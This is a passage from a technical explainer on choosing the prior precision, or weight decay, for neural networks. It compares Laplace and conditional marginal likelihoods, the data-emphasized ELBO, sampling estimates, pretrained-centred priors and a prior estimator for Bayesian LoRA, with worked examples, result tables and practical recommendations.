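More importantly, these bounds describe the average loss of individual posterior samples, not the loss of their averaged prediction. The log marginal likelihood also depends on individual samples, since it equals the average log-likelihood of a posterior sample minus the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. In the HMC experiments, single samples predicted much worse than their average, so a λ that suits individual samples may not suit the averaged prediction.

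### Ranking neural networks

Lotfi and colleagues tested the marginal likelihood on 25 convolutional networks and ResNets, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and following the set-up of Immer and colleagues. With the prior precision λ fixed at 100, networks with a higher Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. The correlation was negative at λ = 0.1 and more negative at λ = 0.001, although λ had little effect on the accuracy.

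The width term of the Laplace formula can explain this. When λ falls from 100 to 0.001, each direction with a curvature far above 100 lowers the log marginal likelihood by a further 5.8. A network with 10,000 more such directions than another therefore loses about 58,000 more, which is over one unit of log-likelihood per training image.

When Lotfi and colleagues optimised λ for each network, the method selected high precisions and the correlation became positive. The correlation was stronger with a separate precision for each layer. With a single λ per network, it was still negative among the plain convolutional networks and became positive only when the comparison included the ResNets.

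These results are stronger evidence against comparing architectures at an arbitrary λ than against using the marginal likelihood to choose λ. Their Gaussian process experiments give more direct evidence on tuning. With fewer than about 20 data points, tuning with the marginal likelihood consistently gave functions that were too smooth. In deep kernel learning, where a neural network supplies the inputs to a Gaussian process, tuning with the conditional marginal likelihood gave better predictions when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the data grew.

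#### Is the conditional version better than validation?

The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low λ. But the ICLR blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* showed that the code behind the original neural network result had computed the validation loss of the averaged prediction instead.

Suppose one posterior sample gives each of two held-out targets a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. Averaging the two samples' predictions gives each target a probability of 0.5, and the product for the pair is 0.25. The conditional marginal likelihood multiplies each sample's probabilities for the two targets before averaging over samples, which gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. This is higher because conditioning on the first target gives more weight to the first sample when predicting the second target.

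Lotfi and colleagues corrected the code and replied that the error affected one panel of one figure, that correcting it did not change the result qualitatively, and that most of their experiments used exact marginal likelihoods. According to an ICLR blog post, the validation loss of the averaged prediction still tracked test accuracy better than the corrected conditional marginal likelihood did. For the plain convolutional networks, the corrected values were almost identical to an ordinary validation loss computed without posterior samples, so the Laplace samples seem to have added little. Since the conditional version also sets data aside, these results give little reason to choose it over validation for a neural network, unless its gradient is needed to tune many hyperparameters at once.

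### When training has not reached the mode

The Laplace approximation adds its own errors, partly because it covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is $\sin(w)$ and whose prior is uniform between −α and α. Widening the prior brings in more equally good peaks, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate halves each time α doubles. For a neural network with many good solutions, this error would favour too large a λ.

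Another error arises when early stopping or small-batch noise leaves the trained weights short of the log posterior's peak, at a point where its gradient is not zero. If training in the four-point example stops at $w=0.5$ and the weight is held there, the Laplace estimate is highest at λ = 2.47, about nine times the correct 4/15, because a small weight is more probable under a narrow prior.

Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, report that Antorán and colleagues had found in 2022 that this error severely worsens the choice of hyperparameters for pretrained networks. The correction is to use the mode of the linearised network instead of the trained weights. For regression, the linearised network has an exactly Gaussian posterior, whose mode is one step away from the current weights $w_t$:

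$$v^*=w_t-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla U(w_t)$$

The corrected formula evaluates the fit and size terms at $v^*$, using the linearised network's predictions, and keeps the curvature $G$ computed at $w_t$. In the four-point example with λ = 1, the slope at $w=0.5$ is −5.5 and $G+\lambda$ is 5, so $v^*=0.5+5.5/5=1.6$, which is the true mode. Recomputing $v^*$ for every λ gives the correct optimum, λ = 4/15.

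The correction also helps with normalisation layers. The weights before such a layer have no MAP estimate, but the linearised network always has a mode, because its penalty is quadratic and its outputs are linear in $v$. If several normalised layers share one λ, its best value still depends on arbitrary weight sizes, because doubling one layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the best precision for that layer by four. Using a separate precision for each layer avoids this.

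#### Why the online method can still work

The online method of Immer and colleagues omits the slope term even though the weights are far from any mode during training. Lin and colleagues show why this can still give a good λ. For regression, the online estimate is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the linearised network, and the gap between them is

$$\frac12(w_t-v^*)^\top(G+\lambda I)(w_t-v^*)$$

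In the four-point example with $w=0.5$ and λ = 1, the gap is 3.03, so the online estimate is −10.11 instead of −7.08. The gap is zero when $w_t=v^*$, so the online and corrected methods have the same stopping points. At these points, the weights are a MAP estimate and λ maximises the Laplace estimate at those weights. MacKay's original procedure, which retrains the network after each update of λ, is meant to reach the same points.

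The proof also helps explain why training was unstable when Immer and colleagues included the slope term. The corrected estimate gives larger steps in λ, while the linearised network it relies on changes after every weight update. The looser bound gives smaller steps, which can make training more stable.

Lin and colleagues tested both methods on five small regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The online method had the best test log-likelihood or came a close second on each. The corrected method performed similarly on three data sets but was the worst of all the methods on energy and yacht. Networks trained with fixed hyperparameters and early stopping were competitive only on yacht. The weights moved close to the mode of the linearised network but did not reach it.

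Both estimates of the marginal likelihood peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its minimum, so their peak is a poor guide to when to stop. The networks also had no normalisation layers and were trained with full-batch gradients. A large network trained on small batches for a fixed number of epochs may end further from the shared stopping point.

### Why the ELBO underfits

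The gap between the ELBO and the log marginal likelihood depends on λ. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues tried learning the prior from the ELBO and found it "to not be useful, and yield worse results", but they did not publish a comparison. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2026) explains why this happens when a network has far more weights than training examples and the approximate posterior has the same variance $\sigma_q^2$ for every weight.

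Their first lemma concerns a linear regression on $D$ fixed random features, with prior variance 1 for every weight. The features are scaled so that their squares sum to about 1 for each example, whatever $D$ is. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the part of the ELBO that depends on $\sigma_q^2$ is

$$-\frac{N}{2\sigma^2}\,\sigma_q^2-\frac D2\left(\sigma_q^2-\ln\sigma_q^2\right)$$

The first term is the damage that random weights do to the fit, and the second comes from the KL divergence. The sum is largest at

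$$\sigma_q^2=\frac{D}{N/\sigma^2+D}$$

As $D$ grows with $N$ fixed, this approaches 1, the prior variance. The true posterior is narrow in at most $N$ directions and keeps the prior variance in all the others. A single variance can't match both, and with enough weights it is set mostly by the directions the data don't determine. The predictions at the training points then stay almost as uncertain as before training.

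Learning λ doesn't solve the problem. If the mean of the approximate posterior is at distance $d$ from the centre of the prior, and λ takes its best value, the KL divergence is

$$\frac D2\ln\left(1+\frac{d^2}{D\sigma_q^2}\right)$$

Suppose a network has $D=10$ million weights and 1,000 training images in ten classes. Moving each weight away from the centre of the prior by about 3% of the posterior standard deviation lowers the ELBO by about 5,000. Going from random guessing to certainty about every correct label raises it by only $1{,}000\times\ln10\approx2{,}300$. The ELBO is therefore higher if the weights barely move from the centre of the prior.

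When Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the KL term shrank towards zero, the likelihood did not visibly improve, and the test accuracy was only 28.6%.

### Multiplying the likelihood by D/N

To fix this, Harvey and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood in the ELBO by $\kappa=D/N$, which raised the accuracy in this experiment to 87.3%. The result, which they call the data-emphasized ELBO, equals the ordinary ELBO for $\kappa$ copies of the training set, or for a likelihood tempered to $T=1/\kappa$.

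Their second lemma shows that the posterior variance in the regression model no longer returns to the prior variance:

$$\sigma_q^2=\frac{D}{\kappa N/\sigma^2+D}=\frac{1}{1/\sigma^2+1}$$

For 20 data points and noise variance 0.1, the two objectives give:

| Weights $D$ | ELBO: posterior variance | Data-emphasized ELBO: posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| 1,024 | 0.837 | 0.091 |
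| 1,000,000 | 0.9998 | 0.091 |

When they fitted 20 points on a sine curve with 1,024 features, the ordinary ELBO underfitted. The data-emphasized ELBO came close to the exact posterior near the data but gave too little uncertainty far from it. The low uncertainty is expected, because directions that the data don't determine should keep a variance of 1 but get 0.091.

#### Speed and accuracy

On all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a grid search over separate precisions for the pretrained weights and the output layer took 88.5 hours. The search required 144 training runs, one for each of 36 pairs of precisions at each of four learning rates. The data-emphasized ELBO learned both precisions during training, so it needed four runs, one per learning rate, and took 2.2 hours. The online Laplace method took 4.7 hours.

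Part of this saving comes from the size of the grid. With a zero-centred prior and a single shared precision, Harvey and colleagues used only 24 runs, which would take about 15 hours at 37 minutes each. Accuracy on the full data was 97.0% with this smaller search and 97.3% with the larger one.

The table shows test accuracy (%) for ResNet-50, with the number of training images in brackets. Flowers is a set of flower photographs in 102 classes.

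| Prior centre | Method | CIFAR-10 (100) | CIFAR-10 (1,000) | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | Flowers (510) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Grid search | 67.7 | 87.7 | 97.0 | 86.4 |
| Zero | Online Laplace | 67.5 | 88.2 | 96.9 | 85.3 |
| Zero | Data-emphasized ELBO | 62.3 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 81.6 |
| Pretrained weights | Grid search | 69.0 | 88.7 | 97.3 | 86.1 |
| Pretrained weights | Online Laplace | 35.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 | 22.9 |
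| Pretrained weights | Data-emphasized ELBO | 69.9 | 88.5 | 96.8 | 84.5 |

Neither method of learning the precisions was reliable for both priors. The online Laplace method matched grid search with a zero-centred prior but failed badly with a prior centred on the pretrained weights. This may be partly because training starts at the pretrained weights. MacKay's formula divides by the squared distance from the prior's centre, so λ is very large at first and may hold the weights in place. The data-emphasized ELBO nearly matched grid search with the pretrained centre but was up to about five points behind with a zero centre.

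Choosing from the grid by conditional marginal likelihood gave accuracy similar to that of ordinary grid search, but it saved no time because each setting still needed a separate run.

#### Is it still a bound?

One objection to multiplying the log likelihood by κ is that the result is no longer a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, reply that it is still a bound for classification, because the log probability of a class label is never positive and multiplying it by a number above 1 cannot raise the total. This argument fails for regression, where a density can exceed 1 and its log can therefore be positive. For example, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a perfectly predicted target has a log density of 1.38, and multiplying it by κ = 51 gives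 about 71.

Even for classification, the bound can be extremely loose. If a network with 10 million weights has an average loss of 0.4 per image on 1,000 training images, the log-likelihood is −400, and multiplying it by κ = 10,000 gives −4 million. Harvey and colleagues argue that the tightness matters less than which λ the objective selects. This is reasonable, but then the case for the method rests on its predictions and the lemma, not on the bound. Whether or not the task is classification, the objective is a valid bound on the marginal likelihood of κ copies of the data, but those copies are not independent evidence.

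The objective counts $\kappa N=D$ examples, so the learned λ is equivalent to a weight decay of $\omega=\lambda/D$ instead of $\lambda/N$. With 10 million weights, λ = 1,000 corresponds to ω = 0.0001. Using the same λ in a sampler that counts each image once would make the prior 10,000 times too strong relative to the data.

In practice the method works more like automatic tuning of weight decay than like Bayesian averaging. Harvey and colleagues found that predicting with the posterior mean alone was about as accurate as averaging ten samples. They also found that a κ far above $D/N$ performs poorly, because the penalty on the weights then almost disappears.

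### Estimating the marginal likelihood by sampling

With an accurate estimate of the marginal likelihood, we could tell whether a bad choice of precision comes from approximation error or from the marginal likelihood itself. Averaging the likelihood over weights drawn from the prior gives an unbiased estimate, but it is useless because almost no random network fits the data. Sampling methods therefore move from the prior to the posterior in many small steps and measure the change at each step.

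Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, starts with 1,000 weight vectors from the prior and gradually lowers a ceiling on the training loss. At each step, the method estimates how much of the prior's probability lies below the new ceiling, then uses gradients to move the remaining vectors around. If $F(E)$ is the prior probability that the summed training loss is below $E$, the marginal likelihood is

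$$p(\mathcal{D})=\int e^{-E}\,dF(E)$$

With a hard ceiling, the gradient of the loss would not guide vectors that are already below it. Yallup therefore softens the ceiling so that it pushes the vectors away. On Gaussian test problems with known answers, the average error in the log marginal likelihood was 0.02 in 10 dimensions and 0.89 in 10,000.

Yallup then compared tanh and ReLU activations in networks of 528 to 1,280 weights on five small classification data sets. The table shows the log marginal likelihood with tanh minus the value with ReLU, so a positive number means the marginal likelihood is higher with tanh. The last two columns give the test NLL of the posterior average.

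| Data set | Sampling | Laplace | NLL, tanh | NLL, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | −6.0 | +2.3 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Heart | +7.7 | +19.6 | 0.464 | 0.465 |
| Sonar | +5.3 | +15.7 | 0.458 | 0.444 |
| Australian | +10.5 | +36.9 | 0.319 | 0.324 |
| Red wine | −37.3 | +15.9 | 0.909 | 0.930 |

A second sampling method agreed with the first to within 0.6 on every data set. The Laplace approximation always favoured tanh, which was the wrong activation on glass and red wine. On the other three data sets it overstated the difference by a factor of two to four.

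The accurate estimates did not reliably identify the activation with the lower test NLL either. They favoured a different activation on glass, sonar and red wine. On red wine, the sampled marginal likelihood favoured ReLU by 37, although tanh predicted slightly better. This supports the argument of Lotfi and colleagues that the marginal likelihood itself can rank models wrongly. The evidence is weak, because the NLL differences are small and come from a single split with a tenth of each data set held out for testing.

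Yallup fixed the prior variance at 1, so these results compare activations rather than precisions. Choosing λ doesn't require the marginal likelihood itself, only its slope, which posterior samples provide:

$$\frac{\partial\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid\lambda)}{\partial\ln\lambda}=\frac12\left(D-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

This formula is exact for any posterior, whereas MacKay derived the matching condition for a Gaussian one. But in a large network it needs very accurate samples. With a million weights, most of them undetermined by the data, $D$ and $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert^2$ are both close to a million and may differ by only a few thousand. If the sampled average squared weight is 1% too small, the difference is off by about 10,000, which is enough to push λ in the wrong direction.

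## How is the precision tuned in practice?

Most people who train networks try several values of the weight decay coefficient ω and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data, without ever estimating a prior precision λ. Those who also want Bayesian predictions often fit a separate precision after training and use it only to set the width of the posterior. Fine-tuning also involves choosing whether to centre the prior at zero or at the pretrained weights.

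### Searching over weight decay

A typical search has four steps:

1. Hold out part of the training data, for example a fifth, as a validation set.
2. Pick several values of ω and of the learning rate η, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
3. Train one network for every combination.
4. Keep the combination with the best validation score and retrain with it on all the data.

Spacing the values of λ logarithmically makes sense because small changes in λ rarely matter. Along a direction with curvature $h$, MAP training keeps a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the best-fitting weight, which is 91% when λ is a tenth of $h$ and 9% when λ is ten times $h$.

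In the fine-tuning paper *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) searched seven learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, each with eight weight decay settings (zero and seven values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$). The search took 56 runs of 30,000 steps each. With batches of 128 images, one run is about 77 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and the whole search is about 4,300 passes.

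Among other search strategies, successive halving stops the weakest runs early, and Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to pick the next candidate. Harvey and colleagues point out that these methods still need a validation set and a separate run for each candidate.

The validation score is also noisy. With 1,000 validation images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point, which can exceed the difference between neighbouring values of ω. The noise partly cancels when comparing two networks if they make their mistakes on the same images. With 13 validation examples, the standard error is about eight points, so the search is close to guessing.

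#### Learning rate and training length

The learning rate η needs tuning together with ω. If the product ηω matters more than ω alone, as in the moving-average account of AdamW, good settings lie along a diagonal of the grid, with higher learning rates paired with lower ω. Tuning ω at one learning rate, then tuning the learning rate with that ω fixed, can miss the best combination.

Searching over η and ηω instead removes the diagonal. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues in effect did this, because their code divides the weight decay setting by the learning rate. However, the same setting then gives very different priors at different learning rates. With 50,000 images, a setting of 0.0001 corresponds to λ = 50 at a learning rate of 0.1 and to λ = 50,000 at a learning rate of 0.0001.

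The best ω can depend on training length because weight decay acts gradually. Under plain gradient descent, a weight that the data don't constrain keeps a fraction $e^{-\eta\omega t}$ of its starting value after $t$ steps. With η = 0.01 and ω = 0.0005, it keeps 86% after 30,000 steps and 22% after 300,000. The shorter run stops far from the MAP estimate, so the best ω from short trial runs may be too strong for a long one.

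### A second precision after training

The Laplace approximation needs a prior precision to set its width, and the obvious choice is the λ used in training. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the common alternative, which treats MAP training and the Gaussian fit as independent steps, so λ can take one value in training and an unrelated one afterwards. The second search needs no retraining and also works for networks that someone else trained.

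In theory the two steps are not independent, because the Laplace approximation is an expansion around the peak of the posterior, and the peak depends on λ. In the four-point example, training with λ = 1 gives a weight of 1.6. Switching to λ = 4/15 afterwards gives a Gaussian with the right variance for the new prior, 0.234, but centred at 1.6 instead of 1.875. This Gaussian is not the posterior for either prior. *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (2024) states that changing λ after training "technically invalidates" the Laplace approximation, but also reports that Laplace methods need this change for good results.

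#### Why it works anyway

The mismatch in the centre is often small. The MAP estimate under either precision is close to the best-fitting value in directions where the curvature is far above both precisions, and close to zero in directions where the curvature is close to zero. It moves much only in directions where the curvature is in between.

The width has a much larger effect on the predictions. Suppose that a two-class network has a score of 4 for some input, and that the variance of this score is 100/λ, as it would be if the data hardly constrained the relevant weights. The approximation from Kristiadi and colleagues used earlier then gives:

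| λ | Variance of the score | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 0.982 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.653 |

With two classes, this kind of tuning never changes the predicted class, so it affects confidence but not accuracy. A very large λ reproduces the MAP network, so if the search includes such values, the tuned approximation can't score worse than the MAP network on the validation set.

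The fitted λ also compensates for other errors, such as a crude curvature matrix or a wrong count of the training examples, so it is better to think of it as a calibration setting than as an estimate of how large the weights should be. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) defines the task as finding the precision that gives calibrated uncertainty while keeping the trained weights fixed.

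Kristiadi and colleagues call tuning a single precision a very limited form of calibration, so they added trainable hidden units. The results of Daxberger and colleagues on inputs unlike the CIFAR-10 training images show the same limit. The average confidence on such inputs was 76% for the MAP network, 69% for the default Laplace approximation and 56% for a version they chose for its robustness. But the score for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones barely changed, from 0.921 for the MAP network to 0.922 and 0.924 for the two Laplace versions. A deep ensemble reached 0.940.

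#### Choosing the second value

The simplest method is to choose the precision that maximises the likelihood of validation data, but this tends to leave the network overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards uncertain predictions on a separate set of outliers. Maximising the marginal likelihood requires neither validation data nor outliers, and it is the default in the software of Daxberger and colleagues.

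Weber and colleagues compared tuning by marginal likelihood with direct tuning of the NLL on their sine-curve problem, using linearised predictions. When they searched over λ alone, the marginal likelihood gave a lower NLL for three of the four curvature approximations. Gradient-based tuning of λ together with the noise variance gave mixed results. With a distribution over the last layer only and direct tuning of the NLL, joint tuning lowered the NLL from 1.28 to 0.45. With a diagonal curvature matrix, it raised the NLL under both criteria, from 0.77 to 2.24 for the marginal likelihood. In regression, tuning the noise variance too is worth trying, but it can make the predictions worse.

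Daxberger and colleagues recommend a last-layer approximation with a separately fitted λ when a well-trained network is available. This added almost no training or prediction time, while ensembles, variational inference and a sampler took two to five times as long as one network. When good training settings are unknown, they recommend the online method of Immer and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, where others had already found good settings, the separate fit did better, but without augmentation the online method could do better.

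### Priors centred on pretrained weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls a pretrained network towards zero and so away from what it has learned. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed penalising the distance from the pretrained weights $w_0$ instead, a method called L2-SP. The new output layer, with weights $v$, has no pretrained values and keeps ordinary decay:

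$$\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2+\frac{\omega_{\text{new}}}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The relation λ = Nω still holds, but $1/\sqrt\lambda$ is now the distance that each weight is expected to move during fine-tuning.

This prior suits tasks that resemble the original one. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP beat ordinary decay on Caltech, a collection of everyday objects, but did worse on data sets chosen for being unlike ImageNet. On every data set except Caltech, applying L2-SP to the lower layers and ordinary decay to the upper ones worked best in most settings.

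#### Learning the shape of the prior

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also learn the prior's covariance from pretraining. They continue pretraining for a while with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights, then multiply its covariance by a scale $s$ and use the rescaled Gaussian as the prior for the new task. They tune $s$, which plays the role of 1/λ, on held-out data.

The rescaling is necessary because a posterior from a large data set is very narrow. Suppose every image carries the same amount of information about a weight. After 1.28 million pretraining images, 1,000 new images would move the weight only 0.08% of the way to the value that fits them best. With $s$ = 1,000, the prior counts as 1,280 images and the weight moves 44% of the way. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that too small a scale hurt much more than too large a one.

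They report these test errors (%) on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet without labels:

| Training images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.6 | 61.0 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Learned prior, one network | 75.9 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Learned prior, 10 samples averaged | 73.8 | 43.1 | 21.6 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Zero-centred prior, 10 samples averaged | 86.1 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

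The learned prior helped most with 100 and 1,000 images, where it lowered the error of a single network by about 12 and 10 points. Averaging lowered it by a further 6 and 5 points. The averages are not a clean test of Bayesian inference, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also chose the posterior temperature from eight values between 1 and $10^{-8}$.

The 36.8% baseline looks weak, because the grid searches of Harvey and colleagues, also with 1,000 images, gave errors of only 12.3% with a zero-centred prior and 11.3% with a prior centred on the pretrained weights. The pretrained weights and training settings may differ between the two papers, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the improvement from 36.8% to 26.8% is little evidence of what a learned prior adds to well-tuned fine-tuning. The centre may have made so little difference in Harvey and colleagues' experiments partly because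 fine-tuning is short. As in the calculation above, weights that the data don't constrain can stay close to their pretrained values even when the penalty pulls them towards zero.

The two groups that tried shaped priors disagree about their value. The L2-SP paper found that weighting the penalty by Fisher information did not improve accuracy, but Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that a learned covariance beat using the same variance for every weight. They attribute the gain to correlations between weights, because performance rose steeply as they added the first few correlated directions to a diagonal covariance.

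A shaped prior is also harder to tune. Harvey and colleagues note that the original paper searched scales from 1 to $10^{10}$, while a later paper with the same prior and data sets searched from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Over the ranges each method's developers recommended, the search took 149 hours for the learned prior and 16 hours for L2-SP.

### Estimating λ before fine-tuning

LoRA reduces the number of weights that fine-tuning changes by keeping a pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding an update $\frac{\alpha}{r}UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Bayesian LoRA puts a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$ on every entry of $U$ and $V$. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) proposes a way to choose $\lambda$ from the pretrained network and the training examples before any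 fine-tuning.

#### How the estimator works

Each entry of the update is α/r times a sum of $r$ products. Each product has variance $1/\lambda^2$, so the entry has variance $\theta=\alpha^2/(r\lambda^2)$. The estimator infers θ from the errors of the pretrained network. In a two-class task, let $e_n$ be the label (0 or 1) of example $n$ minus the probability that the pretrained network gives to class 1, and let $g_n$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the adapted matrices.

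If one update explains what the pretrained network gets wrong, it must explain all the examples at once. Two examples with similar gradients should then have errors of the same sign, and examples with opposed gradients should have errors of opposite signs. Label noise is independent between examples, so it averages out of products of errors from different examples. Write $k_{nm}$ for the inner product of the gradients $g_n$ and $g_m$. To first order, the expected product of the two errors is $\theta k_{nm}$. A least-squares fit that counts each pair once gives

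$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{n<m}k_{nm}\,e_ne_m}{\sum_{n<m}k_{nm}^2}$$

and the precision is $\hat\lambda=\alpha/\sqrt{\hat\theta r}$. For example, two examples with errors 0.4 and 0.3 and a gradient inner product of 2 give an estimate of 0.12 × 2/4 = 0.06. If the second error were −0.3, the estimate would be negative. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues then set λ to its maximum, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state.

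The computation takes one forward and backward pass over the training set and uses random projections to compress the gradients. It took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. Because the method uses the training labels, the result is not strictly a prior, which would be set before seeing the data. Like the marginal likelihood, the method fits the prior to the data, but it fits only one number, so it is unlikely to overfit much.

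In simulations with a known prior, the average estimate of the prior's standard deviation was within 4% of the true value for regression and within 6% for classification. These averages exclude the few tasks with a negative estimate. The approximation holds only while the update changes the outputs by a standard deviation of up to about 0.05. For larger changes, the estimated λ is too large.

#### Results on RoBERTa-large

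Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, using three review datasets (SST-2, MR and CR) and a news dataset (AG News). They fine-tuned rank-8 updates without weight decay and then fitted a Laplace approximation to each. The four methods used the same fine-tuned network and differed only in λ, so the experiment tested the second precision. The network they call the MAP estimate was trained without a prior, and its predictions correspond to a very large λ.

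The estimated λ gave a lower test NLL than the MAP network in all 46 runs, which used 64 to 4,096 examples. It also beat marginal-likelihood selection in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, but at 4,096 examples marginal-likelihood selection had the lower NLL on two of the four tasks. Choosing λ on validation data lowered the NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.09 nats on average, giving the correct class about 3% to 9% more probability.

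The test NLLs with 1,024 examples also include results for temperature scaling, which raises each predicted probability to a power fitted on validation data and rescales the results to sum to one. Unlike the posterior temperature, it acts on the predictions rather than the weights.

| Task | MAP | MAP with temperature scaling | Marginal likelihood | Estimated λ | Validation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
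| AG News | 0.747 | 0.314 | 1.034 | 0.395 | 0.307 |
| CR | 0.574 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.218 | 0.190 |
| MR | 0.807 | 0.264 | 0.514 | 0.331 | 0.263 |
| SST-2 | 0.479 | 0.176 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 0.167 |

A single network with temperature scaling beat the estimated λ on every task and came within 0.01 of validation search. Averaging over the posterior therefore improves the NLL on familiar inputs very little when a couple of hundred validation examples are available. The estimated λ is most useful when fewer are available. On MR with 64 examples, 13 of them used for validation, temperature scaling raised the MAP network's NLL from 0.94 to 1.30, while the estimated λ gave 0.48. The pretrained model without fine-tuning did slightly better, with 0.46.

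Every method trained on only 80% of the examples. This puts the estimated λ at a slight disadvantage, because estimating it requires no validation data, so the network could have trained on all of them.

In detecting text from a different task, the estimated λ beat validation search in 30 of 34 runs on the review data but did slightly worse on AG News. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used a score that measures disagreement within the posterior, so their main comparison leaves out MAP networks.

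The marginal likelihood did badly because fine-tuning had no weight penalty. MacKay's formula divides by the squared size of the trained weights, so weights that grew freely lead to a small λ and a very wide posterior. With 64 examples on AG News, which has four classes, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 39.8%. With more than two classes, a wide enough posterior can change the predicted class as well as the confidence.

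#### How the best λ changes with the rank

If θ is the quantity that matters, λ should fall as $1/\sqrt r$ as the rank grows, and the estimate should work at every rank. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this on two tasks with 1,024 examples and ranks from 4 to 64. The best λ on validation data fell almost exactly as $1/r$. On AG News it dropped from 2,512 to 158, a factor of 16, while the estimate dropped from 3,340 to 835, a factor of 4. The NLL with the estimated λ rose from 0.37 to 0.49 over the same ranks.

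The cause is the linearised prediction. Before fine-tuning, $U$ and $V$ are both random under the prior, and the variance of their product falls as $1/\lambda^2$. After fine-tuning they sit at their trained values, and linearisation keeps only the changes in one factor at a time. The variance of an entry is then proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{r^2}\cdot\frac1\lambda\cdot r=\frac{\alpha^2}{r\lambda}$$

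where the factor $r$ comes from summing the squares of $r$ trained weights. Keeping this constant requires λ to fall as $1/r$. So the prior and the approximate posterior need different values of λ, even though both use the same symbol. Temperature scaling removed the loss at high ranks.

#### Training under the estimated prior

The estimate is available before fine-tuning starts, so it can also serve as the penalty during training. On AG News at rank 8, the estimated precision of 2,362 gives each weight a prior standard deviation of about 0.02. With 819 training examples, it corresponds to an L2 penalty with ω = 2.9 on the mean loss, far above the usual values.

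With this penalty, the MAP network itself became well calibrated, and the later choice of λ mattered much less, with all the methods reaching a similar NLL. Maximizing the marginal likelihood now gave values close to the estimate, where before it had given values orders of magnitude smaller. The theory predicts this, because the trained weights are now close to a peak of the posterior for the prior in question. The penalty lowered accuracy on the smallest training sets but made little difference with about 1,000 or more examples.

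The evidence covers one model and four classification tasks. The estimator needs a pretrained network whose outputs are already meaningful for the task. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used RoBERTa to predict a missing word and compared the probabilities of words such as "terrible". They leave text generation and networks with a new output layer to future work.

### Which method to use

- If there are plenty of validation data, search over η and ω together, train every candidate for the full length, and extend the grid if the best value is at its edge. When retraining on all the data, keep λ fixed, which means lowering ω slightly. For better probabilities, try temperature scaling first. Add a last-layer Laplace approximation with its own λ if the network will also meet unfamiliar inputs.
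- If data are scarce and training starts from random weights, use the online marginal likelihood with one precision per layer, so that every example can go into training.
- In pretraining, treat ω as an optimiser setting and don't read a prior precision from it. Tune it together with the learning rate on smaller runs, then adjust it for the length of the final run. If a Laplace approximation is needed later, fit its λ separately.
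- For fine-tuning all the weights, compare a prior centred on the pretrained weights with one centred on zero, especially if the new task is unlike the old one. If a full search takes too long, the data-emphasized ELBO is a reasonable substitute for the pretrained centre.
- For LoRA with a few hundred examples or fewer, estimate λ before fine-tuning and compare the result with the pretrained model, which may still be better. With about 1,000 examples or more, train under the estimated prior and let the marginal likelihood adjust λ afterwards. At high ranks, lower the λ of a linearised Laplace approximation in proportion to $1/r$, or correct its predictions with temperature scaling.
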